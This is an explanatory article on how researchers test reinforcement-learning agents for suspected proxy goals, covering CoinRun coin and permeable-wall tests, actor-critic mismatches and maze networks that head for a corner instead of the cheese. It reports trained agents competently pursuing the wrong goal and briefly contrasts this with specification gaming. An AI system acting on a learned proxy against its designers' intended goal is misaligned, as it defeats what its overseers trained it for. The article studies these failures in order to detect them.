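# Testing trained agents for suspected proxy goals by changing their environment

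## How changing one feature can separate two goals

In reinforcement learning, a software agent acts, a program rewards it according to what it did, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Designers can easily check that the trained agent collects its reward. Finding out what goal it has learned is harder, because several goals may lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. If the coin in a video game was always at the right-hand end of the screen during training, an agent that reliably gets the coin may have learned either to fetch coins or to run to the right.

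Investigators test for a suspected proxy goal by changing the environment. They write down that goal ("run to the right") and find the feature that made it coincide with the designers' goal (the coin's position). Then they change that feature and watch where the agent goes. Since 2022 researchers have published such tests on game-playing agents, maze-solving networks and language models. Investigators may learn nothing if they choose the change badly.

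### Policies, levels and parameters

Training produces a policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a general form in which a policy takes in everything that has happened so far in a run and gives a probability for each possible next action. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less: a reward that arrives after a delay of $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a piece of cheese worth 1 point brings a return of about 0.73 if the agent reaches it on its fourth move ($t = 3$) and about 0.48 on its eighth ($t = 7$), so the best policy for "get the cheese" is to take a shortest path to it.

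A level is one concrete configuration of the environment, such as one maze with its walls and cheese position. Designers usually write a program that produces levels at random, which is called procedural generation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games built this way. Its generators vary the layout of each level, the look of the objects, and where and when other characters appear, so an agent has to learn skills that work across many levels instead of memorising a few.

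An environment parameter is any feature of a level that the investigator can set. *Explore-Go* (2024), a paper on how agents generalise, calls such settings the "context", which the environment draws at the start of an episode (one complete run) and holds fixed throughout.

A generator can vary nearly everything but keep one parameter constant. For example, thousands of mazes may differ in every wall but all have the cheese in the same corner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) modified Procgen games this way in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned to navigate very well but often went to the wrong place when the constant parameter changed.

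### Intended goals, proxy goals and two ways of failing

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, such as collecting the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for much the same behaviour in training but not in some other situations. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. In specification gaming, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores well by exploiting the mistake. An agent that misgeneralizes scores badly in the new situations on the same reward it was trained on.

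An agent may also score badly because it gets stuck, dies or acts aimlessly, which is a capability failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both kinds of failure in the same agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world, and during training a bot that knew the order often accompanied it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they instead swapped the bot for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle. It kept following even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and it scored far below an agent that moved at random. This behaviour exposed a proxy goal, something like "follow your partner".

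Here, an agent "pursues" a goal if its behaviour is consistent with that goal. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. They do not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire anything. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell which one an agent is pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction between the two failures precise. They compare two explanations of a path through the environment. One averages over many possible goal-directed agents, each with its own reward function. The other averages over "devices", which are fixed rules for reacting to what lies ahead, without a goal. They define a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it gets low reward in the test and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.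 To check the definition, they generated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When paths headed for the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. The probability was 0.0674 for paths that imitated a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started anywhere else.

This is decent evidence that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but the researchers scripted these paths rather than taking them from trained agents. They also acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to say in advance which goals are plausible. So investigators mostly sort runs by where the agent ends up.

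For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which seems right for testing. Suppose the coin is moved to a ledge that the agent never learned to jump to, and the agent runs past it to the end of the level. Under the definition by Langosco and colleagues, this could count as goal misgeneralization, since the agent acts purposefully and earns little reward. With the added requirement, it is a capability failure, and the investigator has learned nothing about whether the agent was pursuing the coin.

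When should anyone expect the problem? Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that they consider necessary:

- The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise training algorithms tend to memorise sequences of actions, which fall apart as soon as anything changes, and the result is a capability failure.
- There must be some proxy that tracks the reward in training but comes apart from it in the test. The agent did well in training, after all, so whatever it pursues must have gone together with reward there.

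Langosco and colleagues stress that the conditions are not sufficient. An agent may meet both and still learn the intended goal, depending on which solutions the network and the training algorithm favour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise includes a lemma stating only that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals *may* result in goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues also admit that the conditions are weak, because almost every realistic task needs varied training and offers plenty of proxies. The conditions therefore can't identify which agents have learned the wrong goal, and finding those agents requires a test.

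### Distinguishing levels

Not every level is useful in such a test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) classifies levels in a way that shows why. Let $\theta$ be a level, $\pi$ a policy and $\Pi$ the set of all policies. Let the reward functions $R$ and $\tilde{R}$ represent the intended goal and the proxy goal, respectively. Then $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under $R$, and $V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta)$ is its expected return under $\tilde{R}$.

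A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal, by more than some constant $C \geq 0$:

$$V^{R}(\tilde{\pi};\theta) < B(\theta) - C \quad \text{for some } \tilde{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta).$$

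Here $B(\theta)$ is the best return any policy could get in that level under the intended goal, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. If $C$ is zero, every level falls into one class or the other. With a larger $C$, there is a range between the two classes where pursuing the proxy may lower the agent's return under the intended goal, but by no more than $C$.

For example, a mouse in a maze may have "reach the cheese" as its intended goal and "reach the top left corner" as the proxy. If the cheese is in that corner, a shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the level is usually distinguishing, because a mouse can run to the corner and stay there until time runs out without reaching the cheese. The exception is a level where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy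 then gets zero reward under the intended goal, so going to the corner loses no reward. An investigator who moves the cheese therefore has to make sure the mouse can still reach it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues care about this because training on a non-distinguishing level never gives the agent a reason to drop the proxy. Such a level is also useless as a test, since an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly gets the maximum score.

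Their full term for the other class is "possibly" distinguishing, because the definition requires only that *some* proxy-optimal policy does badly. Others may do fine in the same level because their route to the corner happens to cross the cheese. The definition leaves open how many do, and the example on the 5 by 5 grid below depends on that number.

### The steps of a targeted test

In a targeted test, the investigator chooses the environment's parameters to separate a specific proxy goal from the intended goal.

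1. Name a proxy. This is a guess, though not a blind one. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they rest on simpler features or because the agent meets them more often than the reward itself. Shah and colleagues suggest looking at whatever stayed fixed throughout training, and they warn that there are always many such features.

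2. Find the parameter tied to it, meaning the one whose training value made the two goals coincide. Often this is a position, but it need not be. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters roamed and shields gave protection against them. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around for nearly all of that time, so "always prefer shields" did about as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". The parameter to change was the length of the episode. Over 200 steps the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields.

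3. Set the parameter so that the goals diverge, and leave the rest of the level alone as far as possible. *DistShift* is a small grid world in which, during training, the target always sits in the top right corner and a patch of lava never moves. For the test levels in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), both the target and the lava change place. That is a reasonable check of whether an agent copes in general. As a test of the proxy "go to the top right corner" it is less clean, because an agent could now fail by walking into lava on its way to the right place.

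4. Run the agent, with no further training, and more than once. In the maze experiments by Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, each agent went through 100 episodes for every pair of objects under comparison.

5. Sort the outcomes into intended goal, proxy and neither. Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or that it had reached neither after 200 steps. The "neither" pile needs a second look. It holds the capability failures, but an agent that pursued some goal nobody had thought of would land there too. The apple-and-shield agent is a reminder that outcomes also come in degrees: compared with an agent trained on long episodes it took more shields and fewer apples, yet it did not give up apples altogether.

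6. Compare the successes with the baseline rate, which is how often an agent that ignores the intended goal reaches it by accident. For their coin game, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would pick up a coin that was invisible to it. If an agent gets the coin in 30 per cent of runs, that might look like a weak interest in coins, but if the baseline rate is also 30 per cent there is no sign of any interest at all. The definition by Langosco and colleagues speaks of "low" reward in the test without saying how low, and a baseline rate gives the word some content.

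### An example on a 5 by 5 grid

It is easy to choose the wrong value in step 3, and a small example can illustrate how. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 by 5 grid with no walls and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. A shortest path to the opposite corner takes eight moves, four horizontal and four vertical, in any order, so there are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ shortest paths.

In training, the cheese was always in that far corner, so the agent may have learned to seek either the cheese or the corner. An agent that seeks cheese walks straight to it wherever it is. An agent that seeks the corner picks one of the 70 paths at random and ignores the cheese, though it eats the cheese if it steps on it. This assumes that eating the cheese doesn't end the run, so the corner-seeker has no reason to avoid it.

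If the cheese stays in the far corner, all 70 paths reach it. If the investigator puts it in the centre cell, the corner-seeker meets it on 36 of them, since there are six ways to get to the centre and six ways to continue from there. If the cheese is in one of the two side corners, only the path along that edge reaches it.

An agent that seeks cheese would get it with probability 1. If the agent gets the cheese once, that result favors the cheese goal by a factor of 1 divided by the probability that an agent seeking the corner would get the cheese.

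| Position of the cheese | Corner-seeking paths that meet it | One success favours "seeks cheese" over "seeks corner" by |
|---|---|---|
| Far corner | 70 of 70 | 1 to 1 |
| Centre cell | 36 of 70 | about 2 to 1 |
| Side corner | 1 of 70 | 70 to 1 |

A success with the cheese in the far corner gives no evidence about which goal the agent has, however often it is repeated. The centre cell and the side corner are both four moves from the start, so they are equally hard for a cheese-seeker to reach. Both levels also count as distinguishing under the definition by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, because in each of them some shortest path to the far corner misses the cheese. Yet one success in the side corner is stronger evidence than six in the centre, which have a combined likelihood ratio of about 54 to 1, though weaker than seven.

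That multiplication assumes that a corner-seeker picks a new path at random on every run, but a trained policy may well repeat the same one. If it always runs along the bottom edge and then turns up, it passes through the same side corner every time, and cheese placed there would make it look like a perfect cheese-seeker. Testing with the cheese in one side corner and then in the other would reveal this habit, because no shortest path to the far corner passes through both.

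Suppose a cheese-seeker misses the cheese in one run out of ten, wherever the cheese is, instead of never missing. A miss is then evidence too. It favours "seeks corner" by about 10 to 1 when the cheese is in the side corner and by about 5 to 1 when it is in the centre. A success in the side corner now favours "seeks cheese" by 63 to 1 instead of 70 to 1. The side corner therefore gives stronger evidence whether the agent reaches the cheese or misses it.

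But a side corner is the better place for the cheese only against this particular proxy. The agent might instead have learned to go to the *nearest* other corner, choosing between the two side corners at random. It would then get cheese from a given side corner half the time, so a success there would favour "seeks cheese" by only 2 to 1. The centre cell, which was a weak test before, would now distinguish the two goals in one run, because an agent that walks straight along an edge never crosses the centre.

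If testers placed the cheese at random in any of the 24 cells other than the start, an agent that seeks the far corner would step on it in one run out of three, because each of its paths covers eight of those cells. Testers could also search for failures using a preset score, such as regret (the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent gets there). This doesn't require them to name a proxy goal, but a high score shows only that the agent did badly in that level, not what it was pursuing.

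## CoinRun: moving the coin away from the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it in 2018 and presented it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The character dies if it touches any of the obstacles along the way, some of which move. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A run ends when the character dies, collects the coin, or reaches 1,000 steps. A very good player needs 50 to 500 steps, depending on the level.

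The designers wanted to measure overfitting, meaning doing well on the training levels but badly on new ones. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and then tested them on new levels. With 100 training levels, one of their networks solved 99 per cent of the training levels but only 67 per cent of the new ones. With 16,000, it solved about 98 per cent of both.

The agent's success on new levels is good evidence that it had learned to run, jump and dodge in general, but no evidence that it had learned to fetch coins, because those levels also had the coin at the far right.

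Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random over larger levels, so the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. An agent that only ran right would do badly there. But they trained each agent on that game for 2 billion steps, compared with 256 million for the original, and training still did not fully converge. They meant the original, with its fixed coin, to be easy enough for existing algorithms.

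### The test with randomly placed coins

Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version of CoinRun. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, beside the wall at the right-hand end. Then they tested it on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco posted an early account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, and the full paper followed in 2022.

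The network was small enough to train in about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. It had no memory and received one image at a time.

One possible objection is that the agent has no memory, so it might have been seeking some of the coins it missed and forgotten them once they were out of sight. In the original game, the agent gets a small image centred on the character, so on a long level the coin is out of sight at the start. An agent that seeks coins therefore also has to run right until a coin comes into view, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only from then on. If the character jumps over the coin and loses sight of it, an agent without memory can't know to go back.

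Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and got the same result. Their videos show the agent reaching the end of the level without the coin and staying there until time runs out, with zero reward. So forgetting is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Sorting the failures

Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and as a capability failure if it reached neither.

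They counted capability failures on the kind of level the agent had trained on, but counted goal misgeneralization on the levels with a randomly placed coin, so the two rates describe different runs and shouldn't be added together. This method can also miss a capability failure that appears only once the coin has moved, such as running past a coin on a ledge that the agent never learned to jump to.

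This was probably a minor problem in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent on levels where the coin was always in the last fifth of the level, and that agent could fetch coins from anywhere. So the skills an agent learns while trying to reach the far end seem to be enough for reaching coins elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later added a more direct check for their own environments. They also scored the trained agents on the proxy goal, which they had not used in training, and looked at performance on non-distinguishing levels. An agent that earns little of the intended reward but a lot of the proxy reward has evidently kept its skills.

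### Getting the coin by accident

A character that runs from one end of a level to the other will often bump into the coin by chance, so the agent's results need to be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues measured this baseline by recording how often the character touched a coin that the agent couldn't see. Their standard agent, which had trained only with the coin at the end, missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so seeing the coin may have influenced it slightly.

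Shah and colleagues also used an invisible coin. They trained ten agents with different random seeds and evaluated each on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level got nearly identical rewards whether or not they could see it, so their rewards came almost entirely from touching it by accident.

This is a good control because it removes only the sight of the coin. The same agent, with the same skill at dodging obstacles, still plays the same kind of level. If its reward stays the same, the agent was not using what it saw of the coin.

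Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline in their paper *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, as Langosco and colleagues had done, and tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. Without a baseline, that success rate could mislead readers into thinking that the agent was pursuing the coin and sometimes failing to reach it.

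For comparison, a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time, without reacting to anything on the screen. Training improved on this by only 3.63 percentage points.

Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent earned even these points without seeking coins. It had learned to avoid monsters and lava and to keep from getting stuck, so it survived longer, got further, and bumped into more coins. When they looked at individual levels, they saw that the agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

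### How much chance is in the gap

Could the 3.63 points be a fluke of which levels came up? If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ independent levels, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the trained agent, with $p = 0.5913$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, so its true success rate is very likely between 58.7 and 59.6 per cent.

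Armstrong and colleagues do not state how many levels the random program played. The table shows how the uncertainty about the gap depends on that number.

| Levels behind the 55.50 per cent | Standard error of the gap | 95 per cent interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.31 points | 3.0 to 4.2 points |
| 5,000 | 0.74 points | 2.2 to 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.59 points | 0.5 to 6.7 points |
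| 500 | 2.23 points | −0.7 to 8.0 points |

If the program played 50,000 levels, as the trained agent did, the gap is more than eleven standard errors wide, too large to be due to chance. The interval excludes zero if the program played at least about 730 levels. A program that needs no training is unlikely to have been tested on fewer levels than that when the agent was tested on 50,000, so the gap is probably real.

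These intervals account only for the uncertainty from the choice of levels. A second agent, trained the same way from a different random start, might score a few points higher or lower. Testing one agent on more levels doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Even a real gap doesn't have to come from an interest in coins. The trained agent differs from the random program in at least two ways: it might respond to coins, and it plays better. The 3.63 points combine both effects, and a larger sample would only measure the combination more precisely. Hiding the coin from the trained agent would separate them, because the agent's skill would stay the same. The invisible coin is therefore the better baseline, even though the random program is easier to set up.

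Results are also hard to compare between papers that use different baselines. Armstrong and colleagues remark that their score is quite different from Langosco and colleagues' score. A member of the Langosco team confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines, and thought the new scoring method was reasonable.

### What an agent that seeks coins would score

A success rate also needs a comparison at the upper end. Armstrong and colleagues offer one, because the purpose of their paper was to present a method that makes an agent pursue the coin. The method, a proprietary algorithm called ACE, works roughly as follows:

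1. The trained agent explores 50 levels with moved coins for 50 steps each and receives no information about reward.
2. The algorithm compares what it saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produces two candidate reward functions. One corresponds to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
3. A human looks at one typical image for each candidate and picks the right one.
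4. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the chosen candidate.

The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 levels, and it turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall. A version that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choosing between them, got the coin in 65.42 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues call the 71.70 per cent "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". They are comparing the two agents' margins over the random program, 16.20 and 3.63 points. But if the 3.63 points come from better dodging, the standard agent's margin from pursuing coins is about zero and the ratio means very little. The difference of 12.57 points is easier to interpret.

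The difference is also rather small for two agents with such different goals. If the ACE agent stands in for "seeks the coin" and the standard agent for "ignores the coin", one success in a random level favours "seeks the coin" by 71.70 to 59.13, or about 1.2 to 1. One miss favours "ignores the coin" by 40.87 to 28.30, or about 1.4 to 1. Both are much weaker than the 70 to 1 for a well-placed piece of cheese in the 5 by 5 grid.

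Random placement is thus an inefficient test. It worked in CoinRun because a computer can easily play 50,000 levels. An investigator who could do only twenty runs would do better to put the coin where a character running right seldom passes, such as on a side platform, after checking that the agent can reach it.

### Training with the coin in more than one place

If the agent runs right because the coin never moved during training, moving the coin in some training levels should make this behaviour less common. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. A share of 2 per cent was enough to make goal misgeneralization far less common, and larger shares reduced it further.

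Two per cent of their usual 100,000 training levels is 2,000 levels. In many of those, an agent running right would have hit the coin anyway. If the success rate that Armstrong and colleagues found applies here, running right would have missed the coin in only about 800 levels, less than 1 per cent of the total. Strikingly, so few were enough, even though the other 99 per cent rewarded running right just as well as seeking the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later found that such small shares are not always enough in other environments.

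Shah and colleagues instead set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, in steps of 10, and let the coin drop until it landed on something solid. For one agent, the coin was placed at 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the length with equal probability, so in about two thirds of the training levels it was near the end but not at it.

This agent learned to get the coin anywhere in the level. The rule "run to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin" would also have worked in training, but an agent following it would have run past any coin in the first half. Testing with coins along the whole level showed that this agent was not following that rule.

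Both results are encouraging, but the investigators already knew what to vary. They had noticed that the coin's position was fixed, suspected a proxy based on it, and changed that one parameter in training. Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before an agent is deployed. If the agent had learned a proxy based on another fixed feature, such as the coin's appearance, moving the coin would have left that proxy in place.

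### Moving right or going to the wall

By now it was clear that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin. The results could be explained equally well by two other goals, moving right (the more obvious one) or going to the tall wall at the end of every level, which the coin had always been next to during training. Moving the coin couldn't distinguish between these goals because the wall was still at the right-hand end.

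Langosco and colleagues write that for their purposes it was enough to show that some plausible proxy existed. They ran a second test all the same. They made the end wall permeable, so that the character could walk through it. The candidate goals predict different behaviour in the two tests:

| Goal | Coin at a random place | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Heads for the coin | Depends on where the coin is |
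| Go to the end wall | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stays at the wall, or returns to it |
| Move right | Runs past the coin to the wall | Passes through and keeps going |

The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. If the cases were independent and the agent had more than about a 2.6 per cent chance of stopping at each wall, the probability of seeing no stops in 114 cases would be below 5 per cent. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the agent stops at walls.

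A critic could argue that the agent was "trying" to be at the wall but couldn't manage it. An agent might normally stay at a wall by pushing against it. If the wall then lets the character through, the same habit carries it to the other side, and it would have to turn around to get back. It had little reason to practise this in training, because the coin was always to the right. But if having a goal only means behaving consistently with it, "move right" fits what the agent did and "go to the wall" doesn't.

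No single change to a level will rule out every rival explanation, and this test also doesn't distinguish between some close variants of "move right". An agent that goes as far right as it can and an agent that presses the right key unless something is in the way would both have passed through the wall.

### The policy and its value estimate

Langosco and colleagues also found a different proxy in another part of the network, the critic. They trained the agent with an actor-critic method, so the network has two outputs. The actor is the policy and chooses the actions. The critic produces a value estimate $V(s)$, a prediction of the return that the agent will get from the current situation $s$ onwards.

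During training, the critic helps to judge the actor's choices. In the simplest form, the algorithm compares what happened after an action with what the critic had predicted:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward after the action and $s'$ is the new situation. If $\delta$ is positive, things went better than predicted and the algorithm makes the action more likely. After training, the agent acts on the policy alone, so nothing forces its behaviour to agree with the value estimate.

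To find out what the critic's value estimates depended on, the researchers collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

In the training levels, the critic's prediction of a large reward near the end wall was accurate, because a character there was about to get the coin. The prediction is wrong only when the coin is somewhere else, since there is then no reward near the wall.

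The researchers also computed which pixels most influenced the value estimate. By this measure, the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin. They are cautious about this result because maps of pixel influence are hard to interpret, and they allow that the coin may still have mattered somewhat. The averages over 950 images are better evidence.

When the wall was permeable, the actor's behavior didn't match the critic's value estimates. In a typical run, the value estimate peaked at around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The character then kept moving right while the estimate fell. If the actor had pursued what the critic valued most, the character would have stayed near the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor as having learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning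 that moving right was a proxy for reaching the wall, which was itself a proxy for getting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues explain why the actor did not learn the critic's version only by saying that the two have different inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to learn some solutions more readily than others. A plausible reason is that the two are trained for different tasks. To predict the return well, the critic has to recognise how close the character is to the end, and the wall is a reliable sign of that. The actor only needs to choose the next move, which in training was nearly always some version of "right", whether or not a wall was in view.

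This mismatch between the critic's value estimates and the agent's behaviour matters to anyone trying to identify an agent's goal by looking inside the network instead of testing it. Someone who studied only the value estimates in CoinRun would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have predicted the wrong behaviour in all 114 cases. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic has learned the true value of every situation.

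### CoinRun as a standard example

CoinRun has since become a standard case. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses it to study whether an agent can avoid goal misgeneralization by asking an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. The paper uses the game because earlier work had shown that it induces this failure.

That is a good reason to choose it, but it also limits what we can conclude about other agents. The CoinRun experiments by Langosco, Shah, Armstrong and their colleagues appeared between 2021 and 2023 and used small networks that learned a single game from scratch. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to display goal misgeneralization and so reveal little about how likely it is in practice. The CoinRun results show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not how often this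 happens.

Later accounts also sometimes omit the result of the second test. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". That fits ordinary levels, where a character that keeps moving right ends up there. But a reader who takes "the end of the level" to mean the wall would wrongly expect the agent to stop at a permeable one.

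## Maze-solving networks: moving the cheese away from the corner

In their 2022 maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues used another Procgen game, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot. The researchers changed the generator so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner and trained an agent on those mazes. When they tested the agent with the cheese at random spots again, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

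The result looks like a repeat of the CoinRun result, but the maze network receives an image of the whole maze at every step, so the cheese is in view even if the mouse runs past the turning that leads to it.

### Cheese in a larger corner region

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of networks with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the upper right corner, and made the region larger for each new network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses these networks and lists fifteen of them, with regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the run.

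The larger the region, the more often the network got the cheese in mazes where it could be anywhere. But the networks with regions of 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 did not pursue cheese outside the upper right 5 by 5 squares. Langosco and colleagues were mildly surprised that later networks also kept using the location until the region was quite large.

The habit probably lasted because "go to the corner region, then look for the cheese" still worked well in training. "Go to the corner" was no longer a good proxy, since with a 5 by 5 region a mouse that ran to the corner square and stayed there would usually get nothing. An equivalent two-step rule was available in CoinRun when Shah and colleagues put the coin in the last fifth of the level, but their agent did not learn it. The maze networks seem to have learned something closer to such a rule.

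Even the largest region, 15 by 15 squares, did not remove the habit completely. Alex Turner, who supervised the later analysis, writes in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) that the mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. If the odd sizes in that range were equally common, a 15 by 15 region would cover the whole maze in seven out of twelve cases. A member of the team still found a few videos in which the network trained with that region did not go to the cheese.

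That member was replying to a reader of *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, a 2023 forum post that Peli Grietzer drafted about the same networks. The reader suspected that a small change in training would make the behaviour disappear. The designers could put the cheese only in 25 squares scattered over the maze, instead of 25 squares in one corner. The reader predicted that the network would then nearly always find the cheese, and the team member agreed that the change would have a good chance of making it more of a general cheese-seeker. The comparison with CoinRun makes the idea plausible. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the levels helped a lot there, but those coins could be anywhere, whereas in a large maze the networks never saw cheese far from the corner.

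### Decision squares

Mini and colleagues focused on the network with the 5 by 5 region because it went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, and they wanted to know why.

The mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The mouse starts in the lower left corner. Its paths to the cheese and to the upper right corner begin the same way and usually split at a square called the decision square.

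Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. The researchers discarded these mazes because reaching the cheese in them is no evidence about the mouse's goal. The same is true when the cheese is in the far corner of the 5 by 5 grid.

The remaining mazes make a sharp test because an agent seeking the corner has only one shortest path, unlike on the open grid. If there is a decision square, the cheese is not on that path, so an agent that sought only the corner would have a baseline rate of about zero for reaching the cheese, apart from missteps.

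Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the network once in each. They dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the upper right 5 by 5 squares, because the network had been trained with the cheese there. This left 5,239 runs, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

This rules out both simple descriptions of the network. A network that sought only the corner would have scored close to zero. This one reached the cheese in nearly every training run, so it should have scored far more than 71.4 per cent if it sought cheese equally everywhere. In one maze that Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) show in their first report (a forum post with the same title as the paper), the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner.

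### Predicting the choice from the maze

From videos, the team had the impression that closeness mattered: the mouse seemed to prefer cheese that was near it or near the corner. To check this, they wrote down 11 features of each maze. Ten of them are distances. The researchers measured each distance both in a straight line and in steps along the maze, for five pairs of places:

- the cheese and the decision square
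- the cheese and the upper right square
- the cheese and the upper right 5 by 5 region
- the decision square and the upper right square
- the decision square and the upper right 5 by 5 region

The eleventh feature is the straight-line distance of the cheese from the lower left corner of the game's 25 by 25 grid.

They then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

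$$P(\text{reaches the cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}.$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the features and $b_0,\dots,b_k$ are numbers fitted to the data. A negative $b_1$ means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when $x_1$ is large. They used a version that penalises large coefficients, which pushes those of unhelpful features towards zero. They fitted the formula to 80 per cent of the runs, checked its predictions on the other 20 per cent, and repeated this with different random splits.

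Someone who always predicts "reaches the cheese" is right in 71.4 per cent of the mazes, so a useful feature has to beat that figure. Six did so on their own:

| Feature | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Cheese to upper right region, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to upper right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% |
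| Cheese to upper right region, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to upper right square, steps | 73.2% |

The other five were slightly below 71.4 per cent. They include all four distances between the decision square and the corner, so the mouse's remaining distance to the corner was no help by itself.

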